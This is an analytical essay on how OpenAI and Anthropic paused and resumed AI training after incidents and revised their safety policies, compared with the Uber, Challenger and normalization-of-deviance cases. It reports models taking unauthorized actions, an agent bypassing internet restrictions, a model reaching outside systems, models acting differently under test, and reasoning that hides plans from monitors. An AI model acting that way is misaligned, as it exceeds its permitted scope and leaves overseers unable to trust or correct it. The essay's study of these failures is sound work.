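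Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had stopped using higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model practises, on its unreleased models for several weeks. It had also paused outside hacking tests of those models and, briefly, its own hacking tests. The two announcements do not strictly contradict each other, because pausing some training tasks is a smaller step than pausing a whole model. But the training pause may well have been under way when Anthropic said that no pause would be necessary, and outsiders could not have known.

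| What the company paused | How it resumed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: internal access to a long-running model | Limited access, after new tests, monitoring and user controls |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on models intended for release | After two weeks of work on training environments and monitoring |
| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | On 28 August, after it introduced new safety and security requirements |
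| Anthropic: higher-risk training environments | Most reinforcement learning, though not all, had resumed by 1 September |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | At the end of August, with new rules for the testers |

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that it had held back some larger runs while it set higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment. It restarted the largest run once the new requirements were in place and continued to hold back some smaller experimental ones. The company therefore wrote the standard during the pause and then judged that it had met the standard.

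OpenAI could hardly have done this part entirely in advance, since nobody can write a precise test for a failure they have not yet thought of. The danger is that the company will feel pressure to choose a standard it can meet soon, because every week of delay costs money and gives competitors time. OpenAI could have answered this doubt by publishing the requirements before checking whether it met them.

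Anthropic resumed the outside tests before it had finished investigating what went wrong, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The company had already identified a failure of operational security. It also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. With an early restart, outside testers may cause another incident, but they may also discover a fault that the company's own staff would miss.

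In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour. It added tests for this, including a deliberately faulty exercise that the model can solve only by exceeding its permitted scope, to see whether it stops instead. But Anthropic conceded that reliably finding the most worrying behaviour before release remains difficult, so passing the new tests is limited evidence that a model is safe.

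OpenAI published more encouraging results when it released Astra as GPT-6 Astra in September. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as an earlier model, Sol. OpenAI warned that a model may behave differently if it recognizes it is being tested. Half of Sol's rate could still be too high, particularly if people give Astra more work. If Astra does three times as many tasks as Sol at half the rate, it will cause 50 percent more incidents.

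In late September, OpenAI again paused work on its most capable models after another incident, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. It did so because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

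Shelving the model fits the rule OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, that bad behaviour alone can block a launch. But "reliably" is too vague to show how often the model failed or what failure rate OpenAI would have accepted. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.1 behaved worse than the version OpenAI had released weeks earlier or whether the company had become stricter.

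### Who had to prove what

Uber kept testing and OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update because nobody had shown convincingly that doing so was dangerous. NASA likewise expected the engineers who objected to launching *Challenger* to show that the launch was unsafe. With Opus 4 and Astra, by contrast, the companies acted because they could not show that the models were safe enough. In both cases, they were following a policy, written earlier, on how to treat uncertainty. Such a policy has an advantage over a decision made just before a launch, because the people writing it do not yet know which product it will delay.

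"We cannot rule it out" is still not a complete rule, because engineers can rule out almost nothing with certainty. The rule also needs a threshold for how likely the harm must be. If a precaution would certainly prevent some harm, it is worth taking when the chance of the harm is greater than the burden of the precaution divided by the severity of the harm. Suppose a disaster would be 10,000 times as bad as the burden of running the classifiers. Running them is then worthwhile if the chance of the disaster is above 0.01 percent. A long pause that is 100 times as burdensome as the classifiers is worthwhile only if the chance is above 1 percent.

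The same doubt can therefore justify a filter but not a pause. For each precaution, a company would have to state a different figure for how small a chance counts as ruling something out.

Conditions for restarting need the same treatment. Anthropic named in advance the finding that might allow it to relax the Opus 4 safeguards, whereas OpenAI set its requirements for the large training run during the pause. Uber's restart depended partly on the judgment of people outside the company, though this did not guarantee a high standard. Arizona's governor had suspended Uber's permission to test there, and the external review recommended changes such as unannounced checks on operators.

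### What an investigator can check

The NTSB could check what people told it against other evidence. The operator said she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes, and phone records showed that the television show had been playing on her phone. Investigators also returned to the road at night and found that the streetlights made the woman much easier to see than the car's video suggested. Anyone who relied on the video might have concluded that even an attentive operator could not have avoided the crash.

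The NTSB also faulted Arizona and the federal road safety agency, and recommended that developers submit their safety plans for assessment before testing on public roads. A company writing about its own accident would be less likely to propose this. But the investigators depended on Uber for much of their data and on Volvo for the simulation. They also published their findings 20 months after the crash, long after Uber had resumed testing.

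No comparable investigation supports the accounts of GPT-4o or Opus 4, but they have the advantage of being written by people who knew their company's reasoning. OpenAI describes having to choose between trusting its numbers and trusting its testers. The NTSB records the reasons Uber gave for its settings but reveals little about whether anyone at Uber argued against them.

Journalists covering the 2026 pauses compared the companies' statements and noticed when a company seemed to change course, but they relied heavily on the companies for accounts of what happened internally.

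### Decisions that nobody publishes

Like Vaughan's study of NASA, these records leave out the decisions that ended well. The GPT-4o case, for instance, seems to show that a company should listen to uneasy testers, but it doesn't show how often testers feel uneasy about good updates. In a hypothetical set of 100 updates, five are harmful, and testers feel uneasy about 20, including four of the harmful ones. Blocking all 20 would prevent four bad launches but hold back 16 good updates.

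If a company launches 20 updates that its testers objected to and only four are harmful, the public will probably hear about those four but will hear nothing about the other 16. The testers will look almost infallible, although four out of five of their objections were wrong. Blocking all 20 might still be the right decision if a bad launch does more than four times as much damage as delaying a good one, but the published failures wouldn't show how many good updates the company would have to give up.

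The benefits of Uber's delay are also hard to assess. Uber's cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash. The delay may have prevented some needless emergency stops on those trips, and perhaps an injury, but investigators cannot examine an accident that did not happen.

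## How informal norms form, spread and weaken

Outsiders rarely see how a company made a particular safety decision, but they can read the policies and guidelines it publishes and revises. Comparing versions can show how one team's answer to an open question became common practice, or how a company backed away from a promise. Three practices that companies adopted voluntarily have a long enough record to trace: releasing a model in steps, keeping a model's written reasoning out of its grading, and pausing development when safeguards aren't ready.

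### Releasing a model in steps

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text in fluent prose, but published only a small version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others or produce spam in bulk, and it wanted time to study these risks before everyone had the strongest version.

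Many researchers objected that they could not check claims about a model they could not run. Some suspected OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and others expected another group to build something similar soon anyway.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. This gave some reassurance about the smaller versions, but it was weak evidence about the stronger full model, which the public had not yet been able to use.

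OpenAI still releases models in steps, but in 2019 each step was a bigger model that anyone could download. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages for a single model. Researchers first train and test it in sandboxes (closed computing environments). OpenAI's employees then use it for practical work, and finally outside people and organizations get access. A model needs a safety review to move to the next stage.

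During training, when OpenAI is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and it now trains frontier models without live internet access. Once people are using the model, OpenAI relies more on the model's own tendency to behave well and on controls built into the surrounding system. This staged approach addresses the danger that a model may do damage before anyone releases it, which played little part in the argument over GPT-2.

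The new steps are also easier to reverse. OpenAI could not take back a GPT-2 file that people had downloaded, but it can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. That makes learning from limited use more reasonable. After the failures that led it to pause a long-running model in July 2026, OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The same failures could also be evidence that the tests before limited use were too weak.

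It is also unclear how independent the reviews between stages are. OpenAI writes that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions, with oversight from a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An engineer reading this would know that a review has to happen, but not which decisions must go to someone outside the project.

### Keeping a model's reasoning out of its grading

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A second norm is that developers shouldn't reward or punish a model during training for what it writes there, because a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide a bad plan instead of dropping it.

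Some researchers were discussing this danger informally by 2023. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI, and later a larger group from several companies and universities, publicly urged developers to protect their ability to read a model's reasoning.

In September 2026 the advice appeared in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which sets out early guidelines for reinforcement learning on the company's most capable models. One guideline, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning. Others include stopping a training run automatically when a monitor detects dangerous behaviour, and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

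The guideline to keep a model's reasoning out of the grader's input is more useful to an engineer than the general advice to keep reasoning readable, because she or an outside assessor can check it by looking at what the grader receives. To follow the general advice, she has to judge how every change to the training might affect readability. However, publishing the guideline doesn't show that a company follows it, and it covers only reinforcement learning.

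A rule about graders also does not address other causes of the problem. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes experiments on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons. One had been trained further on artificial documents, which such a rule would not prevent.

As a remedy, they propose training the reasoning directly, by rewarding a model when its chain of thought is informative about the answer it then gives. They argue that the model isn't learning to fool a monitor, because no monitor judges the reasoning. Monitoring improved in all three cases. It also improved in models whose reasoning had not been degraded, where monitors became better at predicting unsafe responses.

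This conflicts with the strict form of the norm, under which developers leave the reasoning alone, but it may serve the norm's purpose. Engineers of driverless vehicles had a similar problem with the Dutch rule that required a driver. Here, though, a mistake could be hard to see. Even success with all these models is limited evidence about a more capable model that might have something to hide.

The norm may face a more severe test than any experiment if readable reasoning makes products worse. Developers would then have to choose between readability and performance, as in Google DeepMind's example of an agent that explains itself but runs more slowly. A company that has only published a guideline could quietly abandon it.

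OpenAI's September document also proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a *safety case*, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used such arguments.

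In September, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Seven weeks later, it listed them among the processes it had introduced. An outsider could read one of the safety cases to find out whether the company made rapid progress or now uses the term for something less demanding than an aviation engineer would expect.

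### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's pledge to pause was more explicit than either of these norms, and the company has since dropped it. Anthropic built its September 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy on if-then commitments, which required it to have certain safeguards in place if a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, in which Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models improved faster than its safeguards.

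The pledge always had an exception. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, made the exception much broader, so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection.

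This exception was in a footnote, and many people thought the pledge was binding. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change posted the day Anthropic announced it, concedes that it was easy to get that impression and adds that Anthropic could always revise the policy.

Anthropic removed the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but moved a future safeguard, protection of model weights against theft by states, to the recommendations.

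Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons:

- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they finish.
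- Governments have acted slowly, and many now care more about competitiveness.
- One company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organization RAND has described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

Competition causes much of this weakening. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

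These reasons don't all support the same change. Ambiguous tests are a reason to rewrite the thresholds or to act cautiously, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. They are a reason to drop a pledge to pause mainly because a cautious company would often pause for a model that was safe. Such unnecessary pauses matter most if rivals keep going in the meantime, so the argument for dropping the pledge depends heavily on competition.

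Williams and Freund, who published their analysis with the research group GovAI, at first viewed the policy change rather negatively but became more positive. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Under the old policy, doing so would have damaged its reputation, and a pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. They expect a report in which the company admits to high risk while justifying a release to have much less effect.

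They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. If the real problem is that no company can slow down alone, they think Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

Defenders of Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge compare three options. The company could have kept the pledge and paused, which would have put it behind competitors. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have given it a motive to claim that its models added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge openly and report more. They prefer the third because they think a promise the company won't keep is worse than honestly admitting that it won't.

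This is persuasive as a comparison of those three, but there were options between them. Williams and Freund themselves suggest that Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required its board to approve the release of models above a certain level of ability. Neither measure would have forced the company to stop while its rivals continued.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with a nonbinding roadmap of safety goals and a report, published every three to six months, on the overall risk of its models. The reports also cover some models that only its staff use. But Anthropic sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the published reports. The policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

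Anthropic's old policy began with strong future safeguards, which the company could lower if rivals did less. The new policy begins with weaker ones, which the company will add to if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. The two rules could lead to the same safeguards, but someone inside the company now has to argue for adding a stronger safeguard, whereas before someone had to argue for removing it.

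Anthropic still interrupted some of its training a few months after the pledge was dropped, and OpenAI did the same. A company may pause after an alarming incident without having promised to, but employees who ask for a pause can no longer cite a written promise.

### How norms pass between companies

The best-documented example is the frontier safety policy. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and in September of that year Anthropic became the first company to try it, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within a few months, and that these voluntary policies then helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union.

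Anthropic counts this as a success for its policy, which it hoped would start a "race to the top". It may be right, but METR had proposed the idea publicly, so OpenAI might have written a policy even if Anthropic had not.

Research on the AI safety community suggests why companies might take up the same ideas at about the same time. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines how people in this community come to share beliefs and standards of evidence. It describes four ways in which the community's ideas develop and spread: online community-building through career advice and web forums, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. Members of the community are spread across industry, academia and policy organizations, according to Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the work.

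People who read the same forums and papers before joining rival companies could easily bring the same norms with them. This explains how staff could carry a rule between companies, but it isn't evidence that they carried any particular rule. People also argue about norms on these forums. The defence of Anthropic's new policy and the proposal to train chains of thought both appeared on one.

A close community can spread good and mistaken practices equally quickly. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published by the AI policy outlet Transformer, argues that researchers who built their own intellectual world escaped academia's drawbacks but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

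Independent checking may be one of those strengths. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) assessed ten papers on *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine properly discussed their limitations or remaining risks.

The sample was only ten papers, and Navaie coded them alone. The result is statistically compatible with up to about 28 percent of such papers having independent checks. But if papers are one of the main ways practices reach engineers, even that figure would mean that most of those practices arrive without an independent check.

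Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for safety research, including independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. A scoring scheme would let journals, funders and laboratories apply the code, and four levels of disclosure would protect dangerous or confidential information. Navaie intends the code to make safety claims easier to check, and says that following it would not certify any system as safe.

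The code is a norm that still has to spread. Navaie treats its adoption as a coordination problem, because whoever adopts it first takes on burdens that others avoid. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its pledge.

Outside evaluators who work with several companies could also spread norms among them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November 2026. METR, which introduced safety policies in 2023, will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and can therefore inspect some of the practice behind one such policy.

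In Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, people familiar with the negotiations said that Anthropic and OpenAI feared losing trade secrets to rivals through evaluators. One measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets, but it would also make it harder for an evaluator to notice when one company has solved a safety problem that another still has.

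The same people said both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, though it reserves the right to approve reports by firms it has not worked with before. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports and said it redacts confidential information.

The arrangement with evaluators shows that a promise can spread between companies in days and still be weaker by the time one carries it out. Anthropic promised in September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. The agreements OpenAI signed give assessors "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of firms but argues that this access falls short of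 Altman's promise.

Regulation can reach companies that would never have complied voluntarily. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices correspond to the Californian and European rules, and Anthropic has a similar one. But once a company deletes a promise from its policy, it no longer risks a Californian fine for breaking it.

### Whether AI companies are drifting like NASA

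A company may weaken a rule because it has learned that the rule was bad, or because it has become used to the danger. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are predisposed to the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA. They compare these companies with the organizations behind the *Challenger* launch, the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

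They identify four mechanisms:

- *Production pressure* makes safety work look like an obstacle. Eventually the people who want to wait have to prove that there is a danger.
- *False assurance from prior success* means treating the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- *Structural secrecy*, Vaughan's term, means that the division of work keeps important information from the people who could act on it. At Three Mile Island, operators had long handled small faults informally, and nobody analysed them.
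- *Erosion of independent oversight* happens as regulators come to trust the companies they regulate. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

Barkett and colleagues think all four are present in AI development. Companies race each other, and governments treat AI as a matter of national security. Companies take good test scores and uneventful releases as proof that the models and the tests are sound. Safety teams and product teams work separately, and several safety researchers have complained publicly when leaving their companies. The companies also write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

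The last point has the strongest support, since Anthropic's roadmap and OpenAI's stages both rely on the company's own judgement. But "erosion" seems the wrong word, because AI companies never had a strong independent regulator, and in late 2026 they were letting in more outside evaluators than before, although on terms they helped to set. Barkett and colleagues also make a better version of the argument, that outsiders fall further behind every year because people learn to assess frontier models mainly by building them.

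The evidence on structural secrecy is indirect. The responsible AI specialists who could measure problems but not fix them fit the concept of structural secrecy, although they mostly didn't work on frontier models. The claim about production pressure fits OpenAI's launch of the GPT-4o update but not Anthropic's caution over Opus 4.

Barkett and colleagues call their contribution "conceptual rather than empirical" and accept that organizations learning under difficult conditions could show the same signs. They chose the three disasters for their detailed records, so the cases show how the mechanisms work but not how often they end badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found similar dynamics in every industry examined, including oil, healthcare and rail. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because researchers who study the normalization of deviance are likely to choose places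 where they expect to find it.

They also acknowledge that AI companies are much more aware of the danger than NASA was. NASA's engineers did not notice how far their standard had moved, whereas Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge, gave reasons and drew public criticism. Lowering standards knowingly may be just as dangerous, but it would be a different process from the one Vaughan described and would call for different remedies. Training people to recognize gradual drift would not help much if they already know what they are giving up and think competition leaves them no choice.

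### Telling learning from drift

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish the two readings. If companies are learning, their rules should change when they get new information about safety. If they are normalizing deviance, their rules should change in response to competition and become more permissive, and exceptions based on what rivals do should become more entrenched. The published revisions allow a rough first test.

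| Revision | What the company linked it to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Rivals that might lack equivalent safeguards | Looser: a wider exception |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Lessons from its own testing and outside experts | Mixed: clearer criteria, but other policies now cover persuasion |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Ambiguous tests, slow governments and rivals | Mixed: no pledge to pause, but more reporting |
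| OpenAI, from August 2026 | An unreleased model that reached outside systems during tests | Stricter: tighter isolation and permissions |

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the 2025 revision, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes the rewriting that began in August 2026. Competition accompanied Anthropic's loosening, while an incident accompanied OpenAI's tightening. Both processes may therefore occur, possibly in the same company.

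Anthropic's policy also fits one of the more specific predictions about drift. Its exception for competitors began as a clause about extreme emergencies and later broadened. By version 3.0, the policy had an appendix on commitments related to competitors. But in that version Anthropic also promises to try to match a rival's safeguards if they work better and cost about the same.

Four revisions are too few to decide the question, and the reasons given for them come from the companies themselves. OpenAI's stricter rules are also consistent with both interpretations, since almost any organization tightens its rules after an embarrassing incident. A better test of whether OpenAI was learning is how it responded to the smaller warnings before the incident.

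A larger study would need to compare how often policy revisions follow rivals' model releases with how often they would do so by chance. If rivals released an important model every three weeks on average, at random, about three quarters of all policy revisions would come within 30 days after a release even if competition had no effect on them. Researchers should also have people judge whether each revision is stricter or looser without knowing when the company made it or what reason it gave.

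The published versions make such a study possible, but readers could still miss slow change. Anthropic revised its policy three more times between April and May 2026. It provides a marked-up comparison for each of those versions, though its list shows none for version 3.0, the largest rewrite. Comparing each version only with the previous one has the same weakness as NASA's reviews, which started from whatever the last review had accepted, so someone should also compare each new version with the one from 2023.

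Companies could make the question easier to answer by fixing their criteria before they see a model's results. A company may have a good reason to change a threshold after a model has crossed it, but outsiders can't distinguish that reason from an excuse. Anthropic's treatment of models that do AI research shows the difficulty. Its old policy had a threshold for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and Anthropic promised to explain in an "affirmative case" how it had dealt with the risks. The new policy keeps only a higher threshold, for a model that could compress two years of progress into one, so a model between the two levels no longer triggers that duty.

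Anthropic says it restructured the policy before its models reached the higher levels, which is when such a change is easiest to defend. Its experience with the ambiguous biology tests also shows that a threshold can be badly designed, so a company needs a way to correct one. It could apply each revision only to models it has not yet tested, so that engineers could improve the rule without changing the result for the model they are evaluating.

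Companies would also need positive evidence of safety for each new model. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating past releases as precedent rather than proof. A run of releases without a disaster is weak evidence of safety. If every release carried a 5 percent chance of disaster, a company would still have about a 60 percent chance of making ten releases without one. The next model will also be more capable than the last, so even a long record may not apply to it.

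They apply the same idea to staged releases. They want a model to stay at its current stage until there is evidence that it can safely advance, and they want the people with the power to stop it to be independent of those who want to ship it. If a model instead advances unless someone finds a fault, the people who want to wait carry the burden of proof, as they did before the *Challenger* launch. OpenAI's stages meet part of this standard, because a model needs a review to advance. Whether they meet the rest depends on whether the people who can refuse are independent in this way.

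Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI may show what positive evidence looks like. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims, including that training did not encourage models to work secretly against their developers, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Testing the claim about monitors would help show whether keeping graders away from the chain of thought achieves its purpose. Apollo can publish findings that OpenAI dislikes. But if it learns something only from conversations with employees, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation to report it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report only the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.
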